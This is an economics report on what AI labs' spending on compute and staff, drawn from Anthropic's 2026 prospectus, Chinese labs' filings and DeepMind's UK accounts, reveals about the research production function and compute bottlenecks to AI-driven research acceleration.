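# Compute and staff spending at AI labs as evidence about how AI research is produced

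## Research inputs, spending shares and what they can measure

Much of the work at AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is research into making the next model better or the present one cheaper. For this research, they spend mainly on staff and on computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips that the labs own or rent. Economists and forecasters sometimes treat the split between the two as evidence about how AI research works, and in particular about how far compute and researchers could substitute for each other.

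Labs publish little about how they do their research, but their spending gives some evidence of it. The reasoning is old and not specific to AI. A firm that wants to keep its costs down will not go on paying for something that adds less per dollar than something else it could buy. Its purchases therefore carry some information about its technology, even when outsiders can't inspect it.

### What a lab buys

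*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts three inputs to better algorithms: human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI models that help with the research. The paper treats data separately, as something that makes the finished AI models more capable.

This report distinguishes four uses of compute. Research compute is computing power for experiments and other exploratory work, such as training twenty small models with a new method and twenty with the old one to see which method works better. If the new method does, the lab may adopt it in a final training run, which produces the version of a model that the lab releases. Serving is running the released model for customers and free users. Internal inference is running models inside the lab, mainly as agents that write code or carry out research tasks. R&D compute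 means all of these uses except serving.

The staff share is the fraction of a stated total of spending that goes to employees, and the compute share is the fraction that goes to compute. Both depend heavily on which total is used. A lab that spends 40 on researchers, 60 on research compute and another 100 on final training runs and serving has a staff share of 40% of its research spending but 20% of all its spending. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research and development spending among the inputs as one of the biggest unknowns in the subject.

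### Why spending should follow output

A research production function describes how research inputs produce progress. In its simplest form, research output is F(K, L), where K is the amount of research compute and L is the number of researchers. This is a drastic simplification. A single L treats all researchers as equally good, so numbers can always make up for talent. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that, on this view, a large enough crowd of first-year computing students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

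The output elasticity of an input is the percentage by which research output rises when that input increases by one per cent and the others stay the same. If a lab of 1,000 researchers hires ten more, buys no more chips, and gets 0.4% more research done, its output elasticity of researchers is 0.4.

Spending and output elasticities have a simple connection. Suppose a researcher costs w and a unit of compute costs r, the lab can buy as much of either as it likes at those prices, and it wants a given amount of research for the least money. Let MPL be the extra output from one more researcher and MPK the extra output from one more unit of compute. Then:

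1. At the cheapest mix the last dollar buys the same extra output from either input, so MPL / w = MPK / r.
2. Rearranging, and multiplying both sides by L / K, gives wL / rK = (MPL × L) / (MPK × K).
3. Dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by F turns them into the two output elasticities, so wL / rK = εL / εK.

The ratio of spending on the two inputs equals the ratio of their elasticities. If research also has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output, the two elasticities add up to one and each input's share of research spending equals its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this assumption doesn't restrict the model, because research effort has no natural unit and any diminishing returns can be included in the next step, where effort turns into better algorithms.

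Under these conditions, a lab that spends 40 on researchers and 60 on research compute has an output elasticity of 0.4 for researchers and 0.6 for compute. If instead one per cent more of either input raised output by 0.5%, the lab could cut its compute by one per cent, which saves 0.6 and lowers output by 0.5%, and hire one per cent more researchers, which costs 0.4 and restores the lost output. It would then produce the same research for 0.2 less, so a lab with those elasticities would not have chosen to spend 40 and 60.

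The method is standard. Foster, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, a study of American manufacturing plants, note that statistical agencies use cost shares in this way for their official productivity figures. They add that plants must minimise costs and have constant returns, and that even then the equality holds "at least on average across plants and in the long run". AI labs may well fail some of these conditions, for instance because they cannot get all the chips or researchers they want at the going price. If the only problem is that a lab misjudges the value of its inputs, the shares are still informative because, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, they reflect what the firm believes about the value of each input.

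Spending shares can be used to measure how fast research effort grows. If a lab spends 40% of its research budget on researchers and 60% on compute, then adding 5% more researchers and 10% more research compute raises its effort by about 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10%, or 8%.

### How easily one input replaces the other

Output elasticities describe the effects of small changes from a lab's current inputs. Larger changes also require the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the cost-minimising ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If the price of compute halves and wages stay the same, a cost-minimising lab will use four times as much compute per researcher if σ is 2, but only about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5.

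Two inputs are gross complements if σ is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1. Either could be true of AI research. Experiments and researchers would be complements if every promising idea eventually needed a test that used a lot of compute, so that additional researchers without additional chips would mostly wait their turn to run experiments. They would be substitutes if a lab with more researchers could make the same progress with fewer experiments, because its researchers designed them better and ruled out bad ones beforehand.

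To put σ into a formula, economists commonly use the CES function (for constant elasticity of substitution), a production function in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs. Growiec and Muck trace it to a 1961 paper by Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to research compute and labour:

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

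The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much compute counts relative to labour. Three familiar production functions are limiting cases of this one. As σ falls towards zero, the function approaches fixed proportions, where the scarcer input determines output. At σ = 1 the formula above is undefined, but its limit as σ approaches 1 is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input has a constant output elasticity. As σ grows without limit, the inputs become perfect substitutes and output becomes a weighted sum of the two.

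The table applies the function to the 40/60 lab as compute grows and the number of researchers stays the same. Compute, researchers and output are in units that make each equal 1 today, so γ is 0.6.

| σ | Form of the function | Output with twice the compute | Output with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| towards 0 | Fixed proportions: the smaller of K and L | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Gross complements | 1.43 | 2.46 |
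| 1 | Cobb-Douglas: K^0.6 × L^0.4 | 1.52 | 15.8 |
| 2 | Gross substitutes | 1.56 | 41.0 |
| without limit | Perfect substitutes: 0.6K + 0.4L | 1.60 | 60.4 |

In the fixed-proportions row, extra compute is useless from the start, and the derivation above does not apply because the lab cannot substitute one input for the other. In the remaining rows, doubling compute gives nearly the same result whatever σ is, but a hundredfold increase gives results that differ by a factor of about 25. It would therefore be hard to tell these rows apart by observing only modest changes in a lab's mix of inputs, but the disagreements about AI research mostly concern very large changes.

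### Size, change and scarcity

The size of the staff share of spending, its change over time and the scarcity of researchers are separate matters. A small staff share does not show that labs need few staff, and a decline in that share does not show that the supply of researchers no longer limits research.

Under the ideal conditions, an input's share of spending gives only its output elasticity at today's mix of inputs. A 40/60 split is compatible with every value of σ in the table.

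Changes in the staff share are evidence about σ if one knows how prices changed. If the price of compute halves again for the 40/60 lab and σ is 0.5, the lab buys more compute per researcher, but not enough to offset the lower price, so its staff share rises to about 49%. The share stays at 40% if σ is 1 and drops to 25% if σ is 2. One would therefore expect the staff share to fall as compute gets cheaper if the two are gross substitutes, although other things can also lower the share. Estimates of σ for AI labs also depend heavily on what one takes the price of an experiment to be.

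Researchers are the binding input when their scarcity limits output, so that more of the other inputs adds little. A lab with ten researchers and a hall full of idle chips is an example. The 40/60 lab is not in that position today, since 1% more compute still brings it 0.6% more research. But if its σ is 0.5 and its compute grows a hundredfold with no new hiring, doubling compute again would add less than 1% to output, and researchers would be binding for practical purposes. Whether an input binds therefore depends on the quantities a lab has as well as on σ.

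If researchers were the binding constraint at a lab that met all the ideal conditions, the elasticity of compute would be close to zero and the lab would spend nearly all of its research budget on staff. Taken at face value, a low staff share is therefore evidence against the claim that researchers are the binding constraint now. That evidence is much weaker if the lab would like to hire more people at the going wage but cannot find them.

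An input with a small share of spending can still be indispensable, even if a little more of it would add almost nothing, because shares and output elasticities describe only the effect of small changes. Suppose two labs have identical spending, with 5% going to staff, and differ only in σ, the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute. If σ is 0.5, losing nine-tenths of its researchers would reduce a lab's research output by about 31%, and losing all of them would end its research altogether. If σ is 2, losing every researcher would reduce output by only about 10%.

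### AI that works on AI

These distinctions matter for the claim that AI could speed up its own development. Whitfill and Wu imagine an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. A lab could run many copies, and each algorithmic improvement would let it run more copies on the same chips. Cognitive labour would grow very fast while research compute stayed constant. The question is whether progress would then accelerate without limit.

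In Whitfill and Wu's model, the speed of improvement depends on research effort, with an exponent λ, and on the quality of existing algorithms, with an exponent φ. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, while a high φ means that past progress makes further progress easier. If σ is above 1, runaway growth requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which they consider possible. If σ is exactly 1, it requires φ + (1 − γ)λ to exceed 1, so the condition depends directly on the spending share, with 1 − γ equal to 0.4 for the 40/60 lab. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of compute caps research effort, and φ alone has to exceed 1. They find that fairly implausible, because progress would then run away even with a constant human staff and no help from AI.

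The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that is sceptical of the bottleneck, gives an example in which labour and compute have equal weight. Unlimited cognitive labour makes software progress roughly 30 times faster if σ is about 0.83, and 6 times faster if σ is about 0.71. The table above supports the note's warning that economists often estimate such parameters where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and that extrapolating them over several orders of magnitude is "truly heroic".

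Raw compute may also be the wrong thing to hold fixed. Forethought points out that more efficient algorithms let a lab run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The usual reply is that the number of frontier experiments matters instead, and these need more compute as the largest models grow. Forethought doubts this, arguing that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade while algorithmic progress has not slowed.

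Human researchers could be the limit instead. Tadepalli's model includes compute for internal inference but not for experiments. It divides research into tasks that AI can perform and tasks that only people can, and treats the tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do cap a lab's output however many AI workers it runs. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61 between tasks, the value in his calibration, the cap is about six times what the researchers could produce alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do nine-tenths.

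## What AI companies report spending on compute and on staff

To apply this reasoning to an actual lab, one would want to know how much it spends on researchers and on research compute. The published figures are mostly company-wide totals that combine research with the cost of selling and running a product. They are still the place to start, because no narrower estimate can exceed them.

Until recently, even figures for AI companies' total spending came largely from leaks to the press. In January 2026 MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of AI models, sold shares to the public for the first time and had to publish detailed accounts. On 26 October Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to register a share sale with the US market regulator. The filing included accounts up to the end of June, and an amendment a week later added results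 for July to September. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that these interim accounts are unaudited. On 17 November Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put the sale at 825 million shares, at an estimated $70 to $78 each.

OpenAI has postponed its own listing, so outsiders still depend on press reports of its accounts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, has sorted the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into common categories. It used MiniMax's and Z.ai's prospectuses and, for Anthropic, press reports that predate the S-1.

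### The total to divide by

Operating costs are what a company spends on running its business, including non-cash items such as pay in shares but excluding interest and changes in the value of financial instruments. If a company publishes its revenue and its operating profit or loss, one can calculate its operating costs by subtracting the profit from revenue or adding the loss to it. In the first half of 2026, for example, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286bn and an operating loss of $0.693bn, so its operating costs were $16.979bn.

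Anthropic's net loss would be a bad starting point for estimating its spending, because most of the loss was not spending. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, the net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0bn, of which $94.3bn came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss to the company. If one counted the whole net loss as spending, compute's share of spending for those nine months would be about 14% instead of 55%.

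Every share in the table is therefore a share of operating costs.

| Company and period | Source and its date | Operating costs | Compute | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Prospectus, October 2026, unaudited | $3.26bn | $2.33bn | 71% |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | Draft prospectus, September 2026 | $12.65bn | $7.33bn | 58% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Prospectus, October 2026, unaudited | $16.98bn | $8.95bn | 53% |
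| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Amended prospectus, November 2026, unaudited | $17.52bn | $9.86bn | 56% |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate from press reports of December 2025 projections | $9.7bn | $6.8bn | 70% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Prospectus, January 2026 | $314m | $180m | 57% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Prospectus, January 2026 | $312m | $192m | 62% |
| OpenAI, all of 2025 | Press reports of audited accounts | $34bn | Close to half of costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier | Unknown |

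### Why Anthropic's compute share fell

Anthropic's line for compute and infrastructure covers chips, data centres and power for all uses. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, puts it at $7.33bn for 2025, three times the 2024 amount. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives $2.33bn for the first half of 2025 and $8.95bn for the first half of 2026, a nearly fourfold increase. Compute still fell from 71% to 53% of total costs between those periods, because all other costs together grew almost ninefold, from about $0.9bn to $8.0bn.

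A large part of that growth came from fees to companies that sell Claude, which are not a research expense. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services, bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest on to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's costs for sales, marketing and partnerships rose from $120m to $3.2bn between the two half-years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which carries Bloomberg's analysis of the filing, attributes $2.7bn of the rise to fees for such partners. Without that $2.7bn, the compute share in the first half of 2026 would have been 63%, so the fees explain just over half of the fall in that share.

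The timing of compute purchases makes the effect stronger. Anthropic pays partner fees when it makes a sale, but it buys most of its compute well in advance. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company contracted for much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute costs did not move with demand in the period. When revenue then rose fourteenfold in a year, the costs tied to revenue rose with it and the compute share fell. That fall doesn't show that Anthropic had changed how it does research or had begun to favor staff over compute.

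Excluding partner fees, non-compute costs, which include pay, rose by about $4.4bn. Some of that pay is in shares. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3bn but an adjusted operating profit of $4.1bn, which, according to Sacra, excludes share-based pay and non-cash donations. The gap between the two figures puts those two items at about $5.3bn combined.

Comparing only the two half-years, at 71% and 53%, also makes the decline in compute's share of costs look steadier than it was. For the first nine months of 2025, Sacra gives compute costs of $4.38bn, and CNN Chile gives revenue and an operating loss that add up to total costs of $7.77bn. Subtracting the first half leaves about $2.05bn of compute in total third-quarter costs of about $4.5bn, a share of only 45%. Non-compute costs were about $2.5bn that quarter, against $0.9bn in the previous six months.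 A single large charge or a big award of shares could produce such a jump. The same subtraction for the last quarter of 2025 gives a compute share of about 60%. Over 21 months, the share therefore went from 71% to 45%, 60%, 53% and then 56%.

### Prices, donations and commitments

The rise to 56% in the third quarter of 2026 is also hard to interpret, because revenue growth slowed, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, while compute costs reached $9.86bn, nearly five times the figure for the same quarter of 2025. About $5.0bn of this went on short-term commitments, which Anthropic describes as significantly more expensive than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

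If short-term compute cost 50% more than multi-year compute, the same capacity at multi-year prices would have cost about $1.7bn less, and the compute share would have been about 52%, slightly below its level in the first half. The whole rise in the share would then come from the price of compute, with no shift towards using more of it relative to other inputs. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that Anthropic expects its use of short-term compute to keep increasing in the near term, so the price difference will probably affect the compute share in later quarters too.

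A $2.0bn charge for the company's donation matching programme lowered compute's share of operating costs. Without that charge, compute made up 64% of operating costs in the quarter. Whether to include it depends on the purpose of the calculation, and for a question about research it should probably be left out.

Anthropic's commitments to buy compute are far larger than its current spending. Rijo reports that Anthropic had signed about $895.4bn in purchase commitments and leases by the time of the amendment, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The company counts these amounts as expenses only as the capacity becomes available. According to CNN Chile, about $69.8bn falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is 1.8 times the third quarter's compute costs at an annual rate, so compute will probably remain the largest item of spending for some time. There is no matching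 figure for staff, because a lab can reserve chips into the 2030s but can hardly reserve researchers that far ahead. Adding the commitments to current spending would therefore inflate compute's share.

### Headcount

The number of employees is another measure of labour input, and it doesn't depend on how accountants value shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports about 5,300 employees at Anthropic on 30 September 2026, roughly 170% more than a year earlier. That implies about 1,960 in September 2025.

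Over the same year, quarterly compute costs rose by 382%, so compute costs per employee rose by nearly 80%, from about $1.0m a quarter to $1.9m, or $7.4m a year. Anthropic would spend as much on staff as on compute only if its average employee cost that much, including salary, shares and all other costs.

These averages cover all of Anthropic's employees, so a new salesperson counts as much as a new researcher. Higher prices for short-term compute also caused some of the increase, so computing power per employee grew less than the spending did, unless other prices fell enough to offset this.

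### Epoch AI's breakdown and the prospectus

Before the S-1, the best public estimate of Anthropic's spending came from Epoch AI, which started from figures in The Information, a technology news outlet. In December 2025, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for the year was revenue of $4.5bn and a loss of $5.2bn before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Epoch AI added the two to get expenses of $9.7bn. The Information had also reported $4.1bn for training models, which Epoch AI took to be R&D compute, and a gross margin of 40%. That margin means 60% of revenue is spent on delivering the product, so Epoch AI estimated the compute for serving customers at 60% of $4.5bn, or $2.7bn.

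The two compute items add up to $6.8bn, or 70% of the total. The remaining $2.9bn covered staff and all other costs, which Epoch AI could not separate.

Epoch AI's compute estimate was about 7% lower than the figure in the prospectus. Its estimate for everything else was about 45% too low, since the prospectus leaves $5.3bn for those costs. This may be partly because Epoch AI had to work from a type of loss that excludes depreciation by definition and, when companies report it, often excludes share-based pay as well. The projection was also optimistic and made before the year ended. Epoch AI called its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

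The missing costs were in the part of the accounts that includes staff. If press reports on other labs' finances omit the same costs, staff shares calculated from them will tend to be too low.

Epoch AI could take staff costs for MiniMax and Z.ai from the companies' prospectuses. MiniMax spent $48m on staff in the first nine months of 2025, or 15% of its operating costs. It also spent $142m on R&D compute, $38m on compute for serving users and $86m on everything else. Z.ai spent $72m on staff in the first half of 2025, or 23% of its operating costs. It also spent $183m on R&D compute, $9m on compute for serving users and $48m on everything else.

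At an annual rate, the costs of MiniMax and Z.ai were between a thirtieth and a twentieth of Anthropic's in 2025. Their revenue was also small, at $53m for MiniMax and $27m for Z.ai over the same periods. This makes their totals more useful in one way, because costs that grow with sales make up a smaller share of them. At Z.ai, almost all compute was for research and development. But it is hard to know whether a lab with a few hundred million dollars to spend divides its research budget as one with many billions would.

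### OpenAI

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which treats the figures as reported rather than filed, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07bn and its costs at $34bn. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft.

That proportion could understate or overstate OpenAI's compute share. OpenAI also rents compute from other suppliers, which would make the true share higher. It has paid Microsoft part of its revenue under their partnership, and counting that money as compute spending would make the estimate too high. In Epoch AI's judgment, compute was OpenAI's largest expense too, but *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* leaves the company out of the comparison because the reports on its finances were less clear.

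### From company totals to research spending

The evidence on the size of compute spending is good. Compute accounted for more than half of operating costs at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in every period listed in the table, although the companies are based in two countries and differ greatly in size. The only exception is Anthropic's third quarter of 2025, which has to be calculated by subtraction. Compute probably also accounted for more than half of OpenAI's operating costs, but the evidence is weaker.

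These shares can't be used as output elasticities, though, because they cover much more than research. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving models took up to 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. A company's payroll also includes people who sell the product or keep it running, and its total costs include items such as partner fees, which are neither compute nor staff spending.

At the two Chinese companies, the staff share of spending depends on which costs are counted. Staff made up 15% of all operating costs at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai, which makes Z.ai look much more dependent on labour. As a share of staff and R&D compute costs alone, the figures are 25% and 28%, so most of the difference disappears. These shares still cover more than research, because they include every employee and the final training runs.

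We can set only an upper limit on Anthropic's staff spending. Its operating costs in the first half of 2026 included compute and at least $2.7bn in partner fees, which leaves at most $5.3bn, or 31% of the total, for staff. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93bn of the compute spending went to training, research and internal use, so staff made up at most about 47% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute. The same calculation gives a limit of about 44% for the first half of 2025. The true shares could be far below these limits in both periods, so the staff share of R&D spending might have doubled or halved while compute fell from 71% to 53% of Anthropic's operating costs.

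## DeepMind's UK accounts as a time series

Anthropic's published accounts are new and only let us put an upper limit on its staff spending. DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, has published accounts for much longer, and they list staff costs separately. The lab is now called Google DeepMind, but the original UK company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, still exists as a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

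British law requires limited companies to file accounts every year with Companies House, the public register, even if a larger group owns them. DeepMind filed only abbreviated, unaudited accounts for 2013. DeepMind's *Audited Financial Statements* (2015) cover 2014, the year Google bought the company, and it filed audited accounts for later years too. These accounts are probably the longest public record of staff costs at a leading lab.

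### Staff costs and total expenses

Administration expenses in these accounts are the company's operating costs, including research. Staff costs for 2016 and 2017 come from eFinancialCareers, a recruitment site, and include pensions and travel. The 2018 figure is from Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, and the 2019 figure is from The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*.

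| Year | Staff costs | Administration expenses | Staff costs as a share of these | All other administration expenses | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £105m | £164m | 64% | £59m | – |
| 2017 | £200m | £334m | 60% | £134m | £54m |
| 2018 | £398m | £568m | 70% | £170m | £103m |
| 2019 | £468m | about £742m | about 63% | about £274m | £266m |
| 2020 | – | about £782m | – | – | £826m |
| 2021 | £969m | £1,254m | 77% | £284m | £1,365m |
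| 2022 | £595m | £1,010m | 59% | £415m | £1,081m |
| 2023 | £826m | £1,391m | 59% | £564m | £1,527m |
| 2024 | £1,012m | £1,114m | 91% | £102m | £1,325m |

The totals for 2019 and 2020 are turnover plus the year's loss (or minus its profit), so they include interest and tax. The same calculation would overstate the total by 7% for 2017 and 1% for 2018. The staff share for 2019 could therefore be a few points higher than 63%.

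From 2016 to 2023, staff costs ranged from 59% to 77% of DeepMind's expenses with no clear trend, then rose to 91% in 2024. At Anthropic, staff accounted for at most 31% of operating costs in the first half of 2026. The notes to DeepMind's accounts strongly suggest that the difference arises because the accounts leave out most of its compute, rather than because DeepMind does research with far more people per chip than Anthropic.

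### Google's compute in the accounts

DeepMind Technologies owns almost no computers. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 lists information technology assets that originally cost £709,000 and had lost all their book value by the end of 2023. The company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, including heating, or an average of about 840 kilowatts. That is plausible for offices but far too little for training frontier models. The figure covers only sites the company operates, so it excludes Google's data centres.

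DeepMind's compute can therefore enter these accounts only when another Alphabet company charges for it. Some of it probably did, since DeepMind attributed the £234m rise in its expenses in 2018 mainly to technical infrastructure, staff costs and related charges. But it gave no separate amount for technical infrastructure in its accounts for 2022, 2023 or 2024. It doesn't have to publish a breakdown, because its accounting standard exempts it from disclosing transactions with other companies in its group.

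DeepMind's compute costs can't have exceeded the total of its other administration expenses. That total nearly doubled from £284m in 2021 to £564m in 2023, which is consistent with growing use of chips, then fell to £102m in 2024. Overall expenses also fell in 2024, even though staff costs rose by £186m. DeepMind attributes the overall fall to "a reduction in recharges from group undertakings", meaning that other Alphabet companies billed it for less.

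DeepMind's use of compute is very unlikely to have fallen by four-fifths in 2024, the year after Alphabet combined its two main AI teams to speed up their work. The ceiling for 2024 is equivalent to about $130m, less than the $142m that MiniMax, a far smaller developer, spent on R&D compute in nine months of 2025. Most of the cost of DeepMind's compute must therefore have been in the accounts of other Alphabet companies, at least in 2024. We don't know how much of the £462m drop in non-staff expenses was for compute that Google charged for in 2023 but not in 2024.

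The staff share depends heavily on the missing amount. If Google bore another £1bn of DeepMind's compute costs in 2024, the share would be 48% instead of 91%. If it bore £5bn, the share would be 17%. We can't determine from the accounts which amount is closer to the truth.

### Prices between companies in one group

Even a full list of charges would be hard to interpret, because independent firms don't negotiate transfer prices, the prices that companies in the same group charge each other. Suppose a lab has £600m of staff costs and uses chips that cost its parent £300m to run. If the parent charges the lab £300m, staff make up 67% of the total. If it adds a 50% margin, staff make up 57%, even though the lab has the same people and chips.

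Inferring output elasticities from spending shares also requires that someone chose the mix of inputs in response to their prices. If Alphabet's managers allocate chips to DeepMind directly and its accountants work out the charge afterwards, the charge played no part in the decision. The relevant cost of the chips would then be the value Alphabet gives up by not using them elsewhere, such as revenue from renting them to cloud customers. When chips are scarce, that cost could be well above both what Google paid for them and what it charges DeepMind.

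Staff costs have a similar problem. According to DeepMind's accounts for 2022, 2023 and 2024, other Alphabet companies directly employ its workforce. They pay the staff and recharge the cost to DeepMind Technologies. In 2024 these recharges came to £1,011.9m, which was all of the company's staff and related costs.

Ernst & Young, the company's auditor, considers the risk that managers could override the controls on these recharges. It reviews the transfer pricing policy and tests the calculations. This is good evidence that the charges follow the policy, but it doesn't show that the policy assigns every cost of DeepMind's research to DeepMind Technologies, and the accounts contain no such claim.

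Alphabet also determines the company's turnover, which comes from selling research services to the rest of the group. The company explained in its 2022 accounts that it calculates its fee by adding a margin to the expenses of providing those services. Turnover exceeded administration expenses by 9% in 2021, 7% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. The company gives no reason in the notes for the higher margin in 2024.

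DeepMind's turnover is not a measure of its research output, because it is a fee based on costs and rises whenever the research becomes more expensive. Turnover fell by 21% in 2022 after staff costs fell, but this does not show that DeepMind produced a fifth less research.

The earlier figures are no better for this purpose. In 2018, turnover covered only 18% of expenses, and loans from the group helped cover the losses. Turnover more than tripled between 2019 and 2020, while costs rose by only about 5%. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* notes that DeepMind gave no specific reason for the jump and mentions a suspicion of "creative accounting". A simpler explanation is that Alphabet began to pay for DeepMind's research through fees instead of loans. In either case, the first profit, in 2020, is very weak evidence of the research's commercial value.

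### Alphabet shares and the fall of 2022

DeepMind's staff costs include the cost of Alphabet shares awarded to employees. This may explain why staff costs fell 39% in 2022, from £969m to £595m. DeepMind attributed that year's lower expenses to "a reduction in staff costs including stock based compensation and other related charges", but did not give a separate figure for the shares.

A drop of that size is unlikely to mean that the lab lost 39% of its researchers, especially as staff costs rose by 39% the following year. The group may have awarded fewer shares or charged for them at different times. If it bills DeepMind for shares at their market value when employees receive them, a lower share price would also reduce staff costs without any change in labour.

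This also affects the staff share, which fell from 77% to 59% between 2021 and 2022. Other expenses rose by £131m, but if staff costs had stayed at their 2021 level, the share would have fallen only to 70%. More than half of the fall therefore came from lower staff costs. An estimate of how easily compute replaces researchers based on these two years would mostly measure changes in the cost of share awards, or in how Alphabet charged for them.

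### Breaks in the series

Google waived a £1.1bn loan to DeepMind in 2019, as Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* reported. The waiver is the largest one-off item, but it does not affect the staff share. Under the accounting policy in the 2022 accounts, when a parent company waives a debt, DeepMind adds the amount directly to equity, so the waiver reduces neither expenses nor staff costs. Equity at the end of 2022 included a capital contribution of £1.115bn, which matches the loan.

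In a smaller change, DeepMind announced in November 2018 that it would transfer intellectual property connected with Streams, its app for clinicians, to another Google company. If the Streams staff moved as well, later accounts exclude their pay, and comparing 2018 with later years would understate the growth of the remaining lab.

The 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other large AI research team, is a more serious break. According to DeepMind's accounts for that year, the merger had "no impact on the operations of the company". Staff costs rose by £232m, as one would expect if the company had taken on Brain's researchers, but this was less than they had fallen the year before, so recovery from that fall could account for the whole rise.

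From 2023 onwards, the research lab Google DeepMind is distinct from the company DeepMind Technologies. The lab includes people from both Google Brain and the original DeepMind, and Alphabet assigns some of its cost to the company. Dividing the company's staff costs by the lab's headcount could therefore give a figure for average pay that is much too low.

### Cost per employee

Estimating how labs respond to prices requires data on wages, the price of research labour. DeepMind's accounts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 don't give the number of employees, presumably because the company formally employs nobody. eFinancialCareers remarked on the lack of a headcount when the 2018 results came out. The accounts would otherwise be an excellent source of wage data, but a regression that uses them needs a headcount from another source.

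A few headcounts from around 2018 are available outside the accounts. Mind Matters (2019) reproduces an estimate of staff costs per employee by Sarah Butcher of eFinancialCareers, who used two of them. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had said in late 2017 that the lab had doubled its headcount to 700 within a year, and LinkedIn showed 838 employees in 2019. Dividing 2018 staff costs of about £400m by the LinkedIn figure gives roughly £478,000 per employee, including pensions and travel.

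That estimate is probably too low, because it divides 2018 costs by a 2019 headcount, and the lab had likely grown in between. If DeepMind had 700 employees in 2018, the cost per employee was about £570,000. In 2019 it was £470,000 to £560,000, if the headcount was between 838 and the roughly 1,000 that The Standard reported at the end of 2020. These headcounts may also include staff abroad whose pay Alphabet did not charge to the UK company. If so, the true cost per employee was even higher.

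The cost per head also seems to have risen quickly. If the lab grew steadily from 350 to 700 people during 2017, it had about 525 on average, at a cost of roughly £380,000 each. Even the lowest estimate for 2018 is a quarter higher. Part of the growth in DeepMind's staff costs therefore came from labour becoming more expensive, so the near-doubling of those costs in 2018 doesn't show that research staff nearly doubled.

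DeepMind's range of £470,000 to £570,000 per employee, or roughly $600,000 to $750,000 a year, is old and covers all employees, not only researchers. It still helps in judging how far compute spending exceeds staff spending at other labs. Anthropic's compute costs in the third quarter of 2026, including the compute it uses to serve customers, came to $7.4m per employee at an annual rate. If its average employee cost three times the top of DeepMind's range, Anthropic would still spend more than three times as much on compute as on staff.

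## Separating research compute from training runs and serving

DeepMind's accounts give its staff costs but leave out most of its compute. Labs that rent their chips from unrelated companies have large compute bills that are fairly well known, but those bills cover everything the chips do. Subtracting the cost of serving leaves R&D compute, and then subtracting the cost of final training runs leaves research compute.

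The remainder is an upper limit on research compute because it includes more than experiments. It also covers training runs that failed or produced models the lab never released, the use of existing models to generate synthetic data for training new ones, and internal inference, which none of the companies below reports separately.

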